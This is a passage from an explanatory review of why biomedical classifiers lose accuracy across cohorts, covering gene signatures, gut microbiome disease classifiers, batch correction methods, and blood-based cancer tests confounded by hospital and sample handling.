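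The third difference can greatly reduce a predictor's accuracy even when no sample was mishandled and the predictor learned exactly what was true in its training study. Suppose the best possible risk score in study A has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome there. If the score and outcome are jointly normal, the C-index is ½ + arcsin(0.5)/π, or 0.67. In study B the genes matter in different proportions. The best score for B also has a correlation of 0.5 with its outcome, but a correlation of only 0.5 with A's score. The correlation between A's score and B's outcome is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the C-index falls to 0.58.

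In an extreme case from the breast cancer simulations, Bernau took the model that had generated one study's outcomes, so there was no training error, and tested it on the other simulated studies. It did no better than chance on several of them.

Batch could still be important. If relapsing patients in one study were mostly processed on one plate, the genes affected by that plate would seem to predict relapse in that study and nowhere else. In a simulation of this kind, that false association would count as a difference in how genes relate to outcome. Zhang and colleagues name unmeasured confounding as a possible source of such differences.

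The second reason is that nobody knows the true model for a real study. In the breast cancer simulations, each study's "true" model was a CoxBoost model fitted to thousands of genes in at most a few hundred patients. Two such models would pick different genes even if both groups of patients came from the same hospital. If Zhang and colleagues built their models in a similar way, some of the difference they removed was probably fitting noise. The evidence that patient mix and expression patterns explain little seems stronger than the evidence for what explains the rest.

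The C-index and the AUC also don't detect one common batch effect. If a new laboratory's readings for each gene are higher by a fixed amount, a score that is a weighted sum of genes shifts equally for every patient. The patients' order doesn't change, so neither metric changes. But a threshold set at the old laboratory could put most of the new patients in the wrong group.

### Ovarian cancer signatures that held up

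Tests of published signatures, whose genes and weights are already fixed, are more directly relevant to anyone thinking of using one. *Validation and Replicability of Prediction Algorithms in Oncology* (Parmigiani, 2018) presents a comparison, led by Levi Waldron, of 14 ovarian cancer signatures in ten datasets. The comparison uses the hazard ratio, where a value above 1 means that patients with higher scores died sooner, as predicted.

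Pooled over the datasets, 13 of the 14 signatures had a hazard ratio above 1, which is the right direction. The best signature came from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Its pooled ratio was between 1.62 and 1.74, depending on choices such as whether to apply ComBat first, and its ratios in individual datasets other than its own ranged from 1.07 to 2.28. The worst signature had a pooled ratio of about 0.93.

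Two signatures looked much stronger in their original data than in other studies. One had a hazard ratio of 9.65 in the dataset that shares its name and year, but between 1.02 and 2.44 in the others. An earlier signature from the same group had a ratio of 7.27 in its original data and between 0.70 and 2.69 elsewhere. Both still had pooled ratios of at least 1.3, so a predictor can lose most of its apparent strength and keep some real signal. However, a ratio of 1.3 or 1.4 is modest for deciding how to treat one patient.

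The choice of test dataset mattered about as much as the choice of signature. The average hazard ratio across signatures was 1.81 in the easiest dataset and 1.04 in the hardest, so whether a group reported success or failure would have depended on which of the two it used for validation.

Some of the weak results may come from errors in the team's own implementations of the signatures. The team could fully verify only seven of the 14, because the published descriptions or data were incomplete. The worst-performing signature was among those it could verify only in part.

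### Do simpler predictors transfer better?

*Best holdout assessment is sufficient for cancer transcriptomic model selection* (2025) found no strong evidence that simpler models transfer better, although small gene signatures are often recommended on the grounds that a simple model has less room to learn the quirks of one dataset. The researchers trained predictors on cancer cells grown in the laboratory and tested them on patients' tumours, then did the reverse. They also tested predictors on types of cancer that were missing from training.

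The breast cancer rankings support the same conclusion, at least if "simple" means "few genes". Ridge regression, which uses all the genes, came first, and the lasso, which uses few, came last. Plusminus, which came second, is simple in another sense, because it only decides whether each gene counts for or against the patient. However, the lasso picked up fewer batch-affected genes in the simulations by Soneson and colleagues. A short gene list may therefore help a predictor avoid batch-affected genes without making it more portable in general.

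*Best holdout assessment is sufficient for cancer transcriptomic model selection* recommends testing transfer directly if the predictor has to work in other datasets, and otherwise choosing the model that does best in cross-validation. A short panel, like the 13-gene one for colorectal subtypes, is still worth wanting because it is cheaper and easier to measure.

### External cohorts in recent work

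Testing on other studies is still not routine. *Machine Learning for Multi-Omics Characterization of Blood Cancers*, a 2025 review, found that 82% of the studies it covered used repeated random splits, and that external validation was less common than internal. The median C-index among 28 studies of prognosis was 0.73. Given the drops in performance in breast cancer, it would probably be lower in a new hospital.

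Even when researchers collect outside cohorts, they sometimes use all of them to choose a model, leaving none to test it on. *Investigating the Prognostic Role of Telomerase-Related Cellular Senescence Gene Signatures*, a breast cancer study from 2025, compared 101 combinations of algorithms on a training set and four validation sets, and kept the one with the highest average C-index, 0.65. This score is likely to be too high because it was the best of 101. If all the combinations were equally good and each average had an independent chance error of 0.02, the best would look about 0.05 better than it was. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the combinations share patients and genes, so their errors are correlated. Choosing the combination on three of the validation cohorts and testing it once on the fourth would have avoided the problem.

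## Gut microbiome disease classifiers across cohorts

Researchers also train disease classifiers on the microbes in stool. These microbes vary with diet, country and medication as well as with disease, and each laboratory's methods distort the measurements differently. Classifiers for colorectal cancer still work fairly well in new cohorts (groups of participants from other studies), but those for autism, Parkinson's disease and most other conditions outside the gut do much worse.

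### What a stool profile measures

Laboratories identify gut microbes from their DNA, usually by one of two methods. 16S sequencing reads a single gene that all bacteria have and often identifies only the genus. Shotgun sequencing reads fragments of all the DNA in the sample and can identify species. Both methods produce a table of relative abundances, meaning each microbe's share of the sample.

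Because the microbes' shares of a sample add up to 100%, an error in measuring one microbe changes the figures for all the others. Suppose a sample contains 50% microbe A, 30% B and 20% C, and the laboratory's extraction kit recovers all the DNA from A and C but only half the DNA from B. The recovered DNA is then in the proportions 50:15:20, which the laboratory reports as 58.8%, 17.6% and 23.5%. A and C look more abundant than they are, even though the kit recovered all their DNA.

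Austin, Brown Kav and colleagues (2024) point out in *Processing-bias correction with DEBIAS-M improves cross-study generalization of microbiome-based prediction models* that every step of profiling works better for some microbes than for others. For example, extraction kits may differ in how well they recover DNA from Gram-positive and Gram-negative bacteria, which have different cell walls. Later steps add their own errors. For *DNA reference reagents isolate biases in microbiome profiling* (2025), 23 laboratories analysed the same two mixtures of DNA from 20 common gut bacteria, so any disagreement between their results had to come from sequencing or software, not from the stool or the extraction.

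Diet, country and medication, by contrast, change which microbes are actually in the gut. *Performance of Gut Microbiome as an Independent Diagnostic Tool for 20 Diseases* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites an Australian comparison of autistic children with their siblings, in which food preferences accounted for most of the difference in gut microbes. It also cites evidence that metformin, a common diabetes drug, can alter the gut microbiome more than diabetes itself does.

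Some differences don't fit neatly into either group. Bowel preparation for a colonoscopy really changes what is in the gut, but whether people give stool before or after the procedure depends on the study design.

### Colorectal cancer in two meta-analyses

*Nature Medicine* published two meta-analyses of colorectal cancer together in 2019, both based on shotgun sequencing. *Meta-analysis of fecal metagenomes reveals global microbial signatures* (Wirbel, Pyl and colleagues, 2019) used the lasso on five studies from France, Austria, China, the United States and Germany. *Metagenomic analysis of colorectal cancer datasets identifies cross-cohort microbial diagnostic signatures* (Thomas, Manghi and colleagues, 2019) used random forests on seven datasets. *Pooled analysis of 3,741 stool metagenomes from 18 cohorts* (Piccinno, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) added six new cohorts to 12 public ones.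 The table gives each analysis's AUCs for distinguishing cancer patients from controls by the species in their stool.

| | Wirbel and colleagues | Thomas and colleagues | Piccinno and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-validation within one cohort | 0.69 to 0.92 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.96, average 0.87 |
| Trained on one cohort, tested on another | 0.07 lower on average | 0.50 to 0.86 | Average 0.72 |
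| Trained on all cohorts but one | 0.71 to 0.91 | Average 0.84, without one thinly sequenced dataset | 0.71 to 0.97, average 0.85 |

The two 2019 papers agree closely, but they are not independent. Each group used some of the other's data for validation, and all eight cohorts that Wirbel and colleagues eventually analysed are among the nine in the other paper. The groups used different software to identify the microbes and different learning algorithms, so their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend much on those choices. It is weaker evidence than confirmation in new patients would be.

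Wirbel and colleagues wrote that accuracy generally held up from one study to another, while Thomas and colleagues called the transfer poor, even though their results were similar. Both descriptions are defensible because the losses varied widely. The average loss was 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so some classifiers lost almost nothing and others lost most of their accuracy.

The American cohort was one of the difficult ones. Its samples had been freeze-dried and stored for more than 25 years before sequencing, and classifiers did worse on them even in cross-validation. Without that cohort, every leave-one-study-out AUC in the analysis by Wirbel and colleagues was at least 0.83.

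### What additional cohorts contribute

Training on several cohorts recovered much of the loss. Wirbel and colleagues gained 0.076 on average by training on four studies instead of one. When Thomas and colleagues added training cohorts one at a time, the second raised the median AUC by 10% to 13%, and further cohorts added less.

The 2025 analysis fits this pattern of diminishing returns. Piccinno and colleagues had twice as many cohorts as the 2019 groups, but their average of 0.85 is only slightly above the earlier 0.84. They compare it with an earlier average of 0.81, which may include the thinly sequenced dataset. They also used newer software that recognises more species, which may explain some of the gain.

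Li and colleagues partly separated the benefit of more variety from that of more samples by drawing small training sets from several colorectal cancer cohorts at once. Training on just 40 samples drawn this way gave an AUC of 0.73 in a new cohort, nearly as good as the 0.74 from training on a whole single cohort. This suggests that variety matters a good deal, though the comparison isn't strict because the single cohorts differed in size.

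Some of the additional cohorts were unbalanced. Two of the 18 contain no controls, and a cohort of American nurses has 448 controls but only 14 cancer cases. Recognising the cohort therefore helps a classifier fit the training data. Relying on this could make the classifier worse, but would not inflate its AUC in a held-out cohort.

Confounding inside a cohort threatens the within-cohort figures more. In the German study, the cancer patients gave stool after a colonoscopy, while the controls came from a different study and had no colonoscopy. In the Turkish cohort added in 2025, the patients came from a hospital and the controls from a university department. A classifier trained and tested within either cohort could use these differences. It is therefore reassuring that the classifiers Thomas and colleagues trained on other cohorts reached 0.90 in the German one.

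### Why the cancer signal survives

These classifiers transfer across cohorts even though cancer has a small effect on the gut microbiome as a whole. Piccinno and colleagues found that it accounts for only 1.4% of the variation in composition. In the earlier data from Wirbel and colleagues, the study a sample came from had a larger effect than cancer.

The cancer signal is concentrated in a few species. Most of the 849 species that Wirbel and colleagues examined varied more by study than by disease, but 26 of the 29 most strongly associated with cancer varied more by disease. The researchers chose these 29 using the same data, which makes them look somewhat more tied to disease than they are. All 29 were more common in patients, and many controls had no detectable amount of them. A classifier can therefore ignore most species, and Thomas and colleagues found that 16 were enough for an AUC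 above 0.8 in most datasets.

More detailed measurements made the shortcut problem worse. When Wirbel and colleagues trained classifiers on individual genes from a catalogue of 9.9 million instead of on species, the AUC in cross-validation rose to at least 0.96 in every study, but fell to between 0.60 and 0.79 when the classifiers were tested on other studies. Choosing features by cross-validation would therefore have favored genes, even though species worked better across studies.

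The best evidence that the species signal comes from the tumour is a comparison between cancer patients. Piccinno and colleagues had stool from 163 Italians with metastatic colorectal cancer in one clinical trial. Surgeons had removed the original tumour in 68 of them, and the other 95 still had it. A classifier trained to distinguish cancer patients from controls in the other cohorts also distinguished these two groups, with an AUC of 0.78. Differences between patients and healthy volunteers can't explain this result, because both groups had cancer and belonged to the same trial. But the surgery may have changed the gut microbes, which could explain part of the result.

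These results do not extend to adenomas, the growths from which most colorectal cancers develop. Thomas and colleagues got an average leave-one-dataset-out AUC of 0.54 for distinguishing people with adenomas from controls. Piccinno and colleagues had many more adenoma samples and still found no significant difference in overall composition. A stool test of this kind could help find cancer, including early cancer, but would do little to find adenomas, which doctors can remove before they become cancerous.

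### Diseases that transfer poorly

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison for 20 diseases, using 83 cohorts with 9,708 samples. Their classifiers had an average AUC of 0.77 within a cohort and 0.64 in other cohorts with the same disease. The AUC in other cohorts was 0.73 for intestinal diseases but about 0.54, barely better than guessing, for metabolic, autoimmune, mental and neurological, and liver diseases.

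| Disease | Average AUC in other cohorts |
| --- | --- |
| Crohn's disease | 0.79 |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 0.77 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.74 |
| Adenoma | 0.59 |
| Irritable bowel syndrome | 0.55 |

This gap was barely visible in cross-validation within cohorts, where the five disease groups did not differ significantly. For irritable bowel syndrome, one cohort had a cross-validation AUC of 0.97, while the other two were below 0.58. Classifiers trained on the first cohort and tested on another, or the reverse, had a median AUC of 0.46. Li and colleagues suggest overfitting, but cross-validation should catch ordinary overfitting. It is more likely that something specific to the first cohort, such as how the researchers recruited patients or processed samples, separated cases from controls.

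These figures come from data that Li and colleagues had already corrected for batch. They adjusted each cohort for recorded differences between cases and controls, such as age and sex, and then for differences between cohorts. Classifiers for diseases outside the gut therefore still performed poorly across cohorts after correction. Li and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit, because most cohorts lacked information on diet and medication.

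*Toward AI-Driven Detection of Asymptomatic Chronic Conditions from Stool Metagenomics*, a review from August 2026, understates the fall in performance by listing it as 0.77 to 0.73. The first figure is for all 20 diseases, but the second is for intestinal diseases only. The fall was from 0.77 to 0.64 for all diseases, and from 0.81 to 0.73 for intestinal ones.

Training on several cohorts helped the weaker classifiers too, but they still performed poorly. With six cohorts each for autism and Parkinson's disease, holding out one and training on the other five gave median AUCs of 0.60 and 0.62. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the improvement and estimated that reaching 0.70 would take about 1,600 samples for autism and 2,400 for Parkinson's. These estimates are probably too low, since performance for colorectal cancer and Crohn's disease levelled off after about 100 samples.

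Recent work has strengthened the case for cross-cohort classifiers more in colorectal cancer than in general diagnosis. In *Meta-analysis reveals microbiome signatures for colorectal cancer*, Pekel, Karcher and colleagues (2026) analyzed 6,779 samples from 27 studies and found signatures that hold across studies, age groups and both sequencing methods. In *A data-driven universal gut microbiome health assessment*, Kumar, Lorusso and colleagues (2026) tried to separate healthy people from people with any of 12 diseases, noting that classifiers able to do this reliably across cohorts were still lacking.

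### What separates the two groups of diseases

Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to location. A disease of the intestine acts directly on the microbes there, and its effect can be large enough to outweigh those of diet and processing. But classifiers for adenomas and irritable bowel syndrome, which are also intestinal, transferred badly. Li and colleagues had expected this because neither condition changes the intestine as much as cancer or Crohn's disease does. The strength of a disease's effect therefore seems more important than its location.

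To transfer between cohorts, a classifier also needs bacteria whose association with the disease has the same direction in each one. In colorectal cancer, three species were more abundant in patients in all seven shotgun cohorts. Of the 44 bacterial groups associated with autism in at least one of six cohorts, most were associated with it in at most three. The most consistent, *Collinsella*, was more common in autistic people in three cohorts and less common in a fourth. Studies of autism and Parkinson's disease may also include different mixtures of patients, since diagnostic criteria vary.

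The number of cohorts explains less of the difference. Autism and Parkinson's disease had six cohorts each and colorectal cancer had seven, yet the best results were 0.60 for autism, 0.62 for Parkinson's and 0.77 for colorectal cancer. The sequencing method could be part of the reason, because the autism and Parkinson's classifiers used genera from 16S data and the cancer classifier used species from shotgun data. Using 16S data alone, Li and colleagues found a significant advantage for intestinal diseases only after excluding irritable bowel syndrome.

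A classifier that transfers well may still not be specific to one disease. Many illnesses can disturb the gut, so a "cancer" classifier might detect illness in general. To test this, Wirbel and colleagues set their classifiers to a 10% false positive rate among controls from the cancer studies, then applied them to people with diabetes, Parkinson's disease, ulcerative colitis or Crohn's disease. Between 9% and 13% tested positive. Classifiers trained on a single study gave more false positives, so training on several studies improved specificity as well as accuracy. Thomas and colleagues saw a somewhat larger effect when they added people with Crohn's disease to the controls, which lowered the AUC by 5% to 9%.

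Age, inflammation and stool consistency could still contribute to the cancer signal. *Gut microbiome biomarkers for colorectal cancer detection*, a 2026 systematic review, identifies age as a key confounder. It finds that *Fusobacterium*, *Parvimonas* and *Peptostreptococcus* are repeatedly raised across countries, but that results for *Akkermansia* and *Bacteroides* are inconsistent. *Microbiome confounders and quantitative profiling challenge predicted microbial targets* examines published cancer markers against body mass index, stool moisture and calprotectin, a protein marker of gut inflammation. If a marker mostly follows inflammation, it may work in every colorectal cancer cohort and still mislead doctors whose patients have other bowel problems.

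Medication can cause the same kind of false reassurance. Suppose most diabetic patients in every cohort take metformin and no controls do. A classifier that detects metformin will transfer well between these cohorts, then fail on people with undiagnosed diabetes, who are the ones a screening test needs to find. The August 2026 review lists a neural network with an AUC of 0.79 in an outside diabetes cohort, much better than Li and colleagues found for metabolic diseases. The AUC among patients who don't take metformin would help show whether that result is a success.

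Acid-suppressing drugs might also confound colorectal cancer classifiers, because they increase the number of mouth bacteria in the gut, and mouth bacteria are a large part of the cancer signal. Piccinno and colleagues got an average AUC of 0.83 using only species typical of the mouth. However, the drugs mainly increase *Veillonella* and *Streptococcus*, whereas the strongest cancer markers belong to other genera, such as *Parvimonas* and *Gemella*, so the drugs seem unlikely to be the main explanation for the signal.

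### Percentiles of each study's own controls

Gibbons, Duvallet and Alm (2018), in *Correcting for batch effects in case-control microbiome studies*, proposed a simple correction that uses a study's controls as its measuring scale:

1. Take one microbe in one study, and list its abundance in all the controls.
2. Replace each patient's abundance with its percentile in that list.
3. Convert the controls to percentiles of the same list.
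4. Repeat for every microbe and every study, then pool the studies.

Suppose five controls in one laboratory have abundances of 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.03%, 0.05% and 0.10%, and a patient has 0.08%. Four of the five controls are lower, so the patient is at the 80th percentile. A second laboratory, whose kit makes this microbe look three times as abundant, would measure the patient at 0.24% and the controls at 0.03% to 0.30%, which still puts the patient at the 80th percentile. The method works without an estimate of the distortion's size, as long as the distortion leaves the order of the samples unchanged.

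Gibbons and colleagues compared percentile normalization with ComBat, limma (a similar correction), and analysing each study separately and combining the p-values. They conclude that percentile normalization is a simple way to correct for batch in pooled case-control studies. Their comparison is mainly about finding microbes associated with disease, so a classifier's developer can't use it to estimate the AUC to expect in a new study.

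Percentiles also discard information. A patient with slightly more of a microbe than any control and a patient with a hundred times more both score 100. Zeros are also a problem because many microbes are missing from most samples. If 70 of 100 controls lack a microbe, a patient who also lacks it could be anywhere from the 0th to the 70th percentile, so the software needs a rule for assigning one.

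A new cohort needs its own controls, with samples processed in the same way as the patients' samples. A hospital could do this by collecting stool from, say, 100 people with a clear colonoscopy and comparing each later patient with them. It would have to repeat this after changing its extraction kit. The controls also have to resemble the patients in diet and age, or the percentiles will reflect those differences.

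When researchers validate a classifier on a held-out study, using all of that study's controls as the reference lets the test labels influence the features. They can avoid this by using only some of the controls as the reference and testing the classifier on the remaining samples.

### Learning each laboratory's bias

DEBIAS-M, Austin and colleagues' method, is designed to estimate the distortion as a correction factor for each microbe in each batch. In the example with microbes A, B and C, the right factors would be 1, 2 and 1. Multiplying the reported 58.8%, 17.6% and 23.5% by these factors gives 58.8, 35.2 and 23.5, and rescaling to total 100% restores the true 50%, 30% and 20%.

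In practice nobody knows the true composition, so the software has to infer the factors:

1. It starts with the profiles from all the studies, the batch of each sample, and the disease labels of the training samples.
2. It multiplies every abundance by the factor for that microbe and batch, then rescales each sample to 100%.
3. It measures how much the adjusted batches still differ, and how well a single classifier predicts the labels in all the training studies.
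4. It changes the factors and the classifier together to improve on both counts, and repeats this until they settle.

Many sets of factors could make the batches look alike, so the software uses the labels in step 3 to favour those that also give a microbe the same relation to disease in every study. Austin and colleagues tested the method on predicting HIV infection and colorectal cancer from gut microbes, and precancerous changes of the cervix from cervical microbes. It outperformed commonly used batch-correction methods on these tasks. Because each factor belongs to a named microbe and batch, a laboratory can also check whether the factors make sense. For example, it can check whether a kit that breaks open tough cells poorly gets larger factors for bacteria with such cells.

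Samples from a new cohort can be unlabeled, but there must be enough of them to estimate the cohort's factors. In the example code in Korem Lab's software documentation, *DEBIAS M*, the user includes the new cohort's profiles in training so that the model can account for their shift. A hospital therefore can't just install a finished classifier and score its first patient.

Without labels, the software can evaluate the new cohort's correction factors only by how closely they make its profiles resemble the others. This is risky if the cohort has a different share of patients. Suppose a microbe averages 1% in cancer patients and 0.1% in controls. In training data with equal numbers of each, the average is 0.55%. In a new cohort with 10% patients, it is 0.19%, even if the laboratory's processing is identical. A correction that matched the averages would multiply the microbe by 2.9 and make healthy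 people look more like patients. Real differences in diet or medication could distort the correction in the same way. The problem would be greatest in screening, where far fewer than 10% of people have cancer.

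## Blood tests for cancer and the handling of samples

Blood keeps changing after it is drawn, and an early tumour leaves only a faint trace in it. A classifier can therefore detect differences in how clinics handled their samples more easily than it detects cancer. The standard cautionary example is an ovarian cancer test that Petricoin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2002. The test used a pattern of proteins in serum, the liquid that remains when blood clots. It identified all 50 cancers in a test set and wrongly flagged only 3 of 66 women without cancer.

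Baggerly, Morris and Coombes reanalysed the public data from this and later experiments by the same group, and reported in 2004 that patterns that worked in one dataset failed in the next. In one dataset, they could separate cancers from controls perfectly using a part of the spectrum that contains mostly instrument noise. In 2005, Baggerly and colleagues found that most of the controls in a newer dataset had gone through the instrument before most of the cancers, so instrument drift could have been mistaken for signs of disease.

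### What changes between the arm and the freezer

Pre-analytical factors are the details of how a sample is handled before measurement, such as which tube is used, how long the sample waits, and how it is spun and frozen. Many newer tests measure cell-free DNA (cfDNA), the short fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. According to *Machine learning enables detection of early-stage colorectal cancer by whole-genome sequencing*, at most about 1% of cfDNA comes from the tumour in early cancer, and often far less.

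The total amount of cell-free DNA is also tiny, at 5 to 10 nanograms per millilitre of plasma (the liquid part of unclotted blood), according to Wang, Mennea and colleagues (2025) in *A standardized framework for robust fragmentomic feature extraction from cell-free DNA*. While a blood tube waits to be processed, white blood cells start to die and release their DNA into the plasma. If a patient has 8 nanograms per millilitre, 1% of it from a tumour, and a long wait adds another 8 from white cells, the tumour's share falls to 0.5%. The added DNA also comes in much longer pieces, which changes the mix of fragment lengths.

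Waiting times might help to explain why studies disagree about cfDNA integrity, the ratio of long to short fragments. Some studies found it higher in cancer patients than in healthy people and others found it lower, as Starkey, Wojewodzic and Rzecki (2026) describe in *Computational Methods and Challenges in Cell-Free DNA Analysis for Multi-Cancer Early Detection*. A study's result would shift in one direction if the patients' tubes waited longer and in the opposite direction if the controls' tubes did.

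The type of tube determines how much a delay before processing matters. Tubes with EDTA, a common anticoagulant, stop blood from clotting but don't stop white cells from dying. Other tubes contain a preservative that keeps the cells intact for days. A tube without anticoagulant gives serum instead of plasma, and cells release proteins and DNA into the serum during clotting.

Spinning then separates the blood by density. A slow spin leaves many platelets (the cell fragments that help blood clot) in the plasma, while a faster one removes most of them. Laboratories that measure cfDNA usually spin twice, because freezing bursts any white cells left in the plasma. Proteins can break down during storage, especially if a sample thaws and freezes again.

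Laboratory kits and software can add batch signatures after samples leave storage. Wang and colleagues took cfDNA from ten healthy donors and prepared it for sequencing with nine commercial kits. Fragment lengths differed only slightly between kits when the software calculated them correctly, and the software settings affected them more than the choice of kit did. The first three DNA letters of each fragment, which many cancer classifiers use as a feature, differed much more between kits. In a plot of the main directions of variation, the samples clustered more by kit than by donor.

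### Patients from clinics, controls from elsewhere

These effects would add noise but give a classifier no shortcut if patients' and controls' samples went through the same steps, but for practical reasons they often don't. Researchers recruit patients in cancer clinics, where a nurse may draw blood before surgery and send it to a laboratory in the same building. Healthy people have no reason to visit these clinics, so their blood comes from volunteers, other hospitals or commercial biobanks, and may have waited for a courier or spent years in a freezer.

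Patients and controls can also differ in age and sex. Starkey and colleagues reviewed ten cfDNA methods from 2022 to 2025 and checked how well each study had matched its groups. In one lung cancer study, the patients had a mean age of 66 and were 76% male, while the controls had a mean age of 32 and were 59% female. If ages within each group had a standard deviation of ten years, age alone would distinguish patients from controls with an AUC of about 0.99, higher than the study's classifier, which had an AUC of at most 0.87.

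Two of the other studies had age gaps of roughly 6 to 11 years between their groups, which matters because cfDNA methylation changes with age. But a study of oesophageal cancer matched its groups on age and sex and also accounted for smoking and drinking, so large imbalances can be avoided.

### Platelet RNA from six hospitals

Platelets contain RNA, and earlier research suggested that tumours change it. One widely cited classifier from 2015 used platelet RNA to detect cancer with 96% accuracy, although its test samples came from the same collection as its training samples. Liefaard, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection*, applied the published protocol to breast cancer and also tested their classifier on samples they collected later.

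The main collection had 266 women with breast cancer and 212 controls from six hospitals in the Netherlands, Austria and the United States. All six hospitals isolated platelets by the same protocol, and one laboratory in Amsterdam did all the RNA extraction and sequencing. The researchers trained two classifiers on 71% of the women and tested them on the rest. The first was a support vector machine tuned by particle swarm, a search that tries many candidate settings and uses their combined results to choose the next ones. The second was an elastic net, which combines ridge regression and the lasso.

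Both classifiers had an AUC of 0.85. The researchers then tested the classifiers on blood from 37 patients and 36 age-matched controls, which the Netherlands Cancer Institute had collected after the main study. An independent party held the diagnoses until the classifiers had made their predictions. In this test, the AUCs were 0.55 and 0.54, with confidence intervals that included 0.5.

A difference in cancer stage explains little of this fall. Only 5% of the new patients had stage IV cancer, compared with about a quarter in the main collection. But for stage I and II cancers in the main collection, both classifiers still had an AUC of 0.81.

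The hospital that supplied each sample is a better explanation. Judging by the counts that Liefaard and colleagues give, VU University Medical Center in Amsterdam supplied 149 of the 212 controls but only 6 of the 266 patients. Labeling every sample from there as healthy and every other sample as cancer would be right for 409 of the 478 women. This rule would use no RNA data, yet its AUC would be 0.84, almost the same as the classifiers'.

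A classifier could have learned such a rule from the profiles. On average, hospital accounted for 19% of the variance in gene activity and cancer for 14%. The model, which also included age, left the other 67% unexplained. On a plot of the profiles, samples from different hospitals formed separate groups, but patients and controls did not.

The genes involved suggest that handling was at least partly responsible. Expression of genes linked to platelet activation differed between the three largest contributors, even when controls and patients were analysed separately. Platelets become more active the longer blood waits to be processed, and the protocol allows up to 48 hours. The Netherlands Cancer Institute usually processed its samples within 2 to 6 hours, and VU University Medical Center within 12 to 24. They also used tubes of different sizes, 10 and 6 millilitres. Liefaard and colleagues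 could not test the effect of waiting time directly because some hospitals hadn't recorded it.

### Two corrections and a single-hospital classifier

The published protocol includes a correction called RUV ("remove unwanted variation"). It looks for broad patterns in the data and removes those associated with hospital, age or the amount of sequencing, unless they are also associated with cancer. In this collection, the hospital patterns were associated with cancer, so RUV left much of the difference between hospitals in place. The researchers also tried ComBat, which made samples from different hospitals mix better.

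| Classifier | AUC in the main collection | AUC in the later samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine, with RUV | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Elastic net | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Elastic net, with RUV | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Elastic net, with ComBat | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Elastic net, trained at the Netherlands Cancer Institute only | 0.65 (two other hospitals) | 0.62 |

Liefaard and colleagues conclude that ComBat removed biological signal along with the hospital effect, while RUV kept both. But most of the gap between RUV's 0.80 and ComBat's 0.59 was probably hospital signal. The later samples (right-hand column) all came from one hospital, so recognising the hospital couldn't help, and the two corrections did equally well there. If ComBat had removed much useful cancer signal, its classifier should have done worse on those samples, though a test on 73 women is too small to be conclusive.

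Training on samples from a single hospital should keep a classifier from learning differences between hospitals, but only the Netherlands Cancer Institute had enough patients and controls for this. A classifier trained on its samples labelled all 100 patients and 146 of the 149 controls from the other two large contributors as having cancer. The AUC was only 0.65, and it does not separate the effect of disease from that of hospital, because the patients came almost entirely from Massachusetts General Hospital and the controls entirely from VU University Medical Center.

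The same classifier also did poorly on later samples from its own hospital. It detected 27% of the cancers and correctly classified 72% of the controls, which is no better than guessing. Genes for platelet activation were less active in these samples than in the earlier ones, although the protocol was the same. Liefaard and colleagues infer that each new batch is in effect a new distribution. Alternatively, the hospital may have collected samples from its original patients and controls differently, in which case the classifier could have learned those differences instead of signs of cancer.

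The researchers also looked for contamination by red and white blood cells. The later samples showed signs of more white cells, but these did not predict which women the classifier got wrong. For future studies, the researchers recommend recruiting patients and controls at the same hospital, recording waiting times and tube volumes, and processing samples centrally where possible. However, transporting samples to a central site adds waiting time.

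### Institution and batch in a colorectal cancer test

The platelet classifiers may have learned almost nothing about cancer. The colorectal cancer classifier in *Machine learning enables detection of early-stage colorectal cancer by whole-genome sequencing* is a more mixed case. Researchers at the company Freenome sequenced cfDNA from 546 patients and 271 controls, using plasma from institutions and commercial biobanks in the United States, Germany and Scotland. Four-fifths of the patients had stage I or II cancer. The researchers counted the DNA fragments from each gene and trained a support vector machine on the counts.

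Institution alone predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.87. Patients were also older than controls, with a median age of 71 compared with 60. The researchers therefore compared random folds with four other kinds of fold, each of which controlled for a background factor. Sensitivity in the table is the share of cancers detected when the threshold is set so that 85% of people without cancer test negative (a specificity of 85%).

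| Folds | AUC | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.92 | 85% |
| By age group | 0.91 | 79% |
| By processing batch | 0.91 | 85% |
| By processing date | 0.90 | 73% |
| By processing batch, with institutions balanced | 0.83 | 71% |

Holding out whole processing batches barely changed the classifier's performance, and a team that stopped there could have concluded that the classifier had no batch problems. Performance fell only when the researchers also discarded samples to balance the institutions, so the result depended on which batch variable they controlled.

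Discarding samples also shrank the average training set from 654 to 264 samples. Sensitivity also fell when the researchers kept random folds but trained on fewer samples, and they conclude that the smaller training set explains at least part of the drop. They don't estimate how much of the 0.09 drop came from each cause, so reliance on institution could account for anywhere from a little to most of it.

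The remaining AUC of 0.83 is encouraging, because predictions from institution alone were about as good as chance in the same balanced folds. The classifier's AUC also rose with the estimated share of tumour DNA in the blood, as it should if the classifier detects tumours. That estimate alone had an AUC of only 0.67, so the classifier must have used other information. The researchers suggest that this information came from changes in immune cells, but differences in handling that the folds didn't control for could also contribute.

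Balanced folds test whether the classifier works when it can't rely on institution, but they don't test whether it would work at a new hospital, because samples from the same institutions can still appear in both training and test data. Each scheme also targets particular factors rather than all of them at once. The researchers themselves consider an independent test set necessary.

### Healthy blood that differs between studies

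In both of these studies, disease and collection site overlapped. Comparing only healthy people avoids that problem, but their cfDNA still differs between studies. Wang and colleagues gathered sequencing data on 430 plasma samples from healthy donors in seven published studies. The samples clustered by study, extraction kit and sequencing kit, but not obviously by age or sex. Because each study tended to use its own kits, nobody can tell from these data which of the three is responsible for the clustering.

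De Falco, Grisolia and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-informed multimodal cfDNA analysis improves sensitivity and generalization in cancer detection*, found clear differences in fragment length between healthy groups from different studies. Fragment length is also a cancer signal, because tumour DNA tends to come in shorter pieces. A laboratory whose methods favour short fragments can therefore make samples from healthy people look more like samples from cancer patients.

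One response is to adjust the data, for instance by using optimal transport to map one laboratory's measurements onto another's. De Falco and colleagues instead designed features that should be less sensitive to differences between laboratories. Within each sample, their classifier, Fate-AI, compares chromosome regions that many tumours have gained copies of with regions that many tumours have lost copies of. More of the cfDNA from the gained regions comes from the tumour, and fragments from there should be shorter on average.

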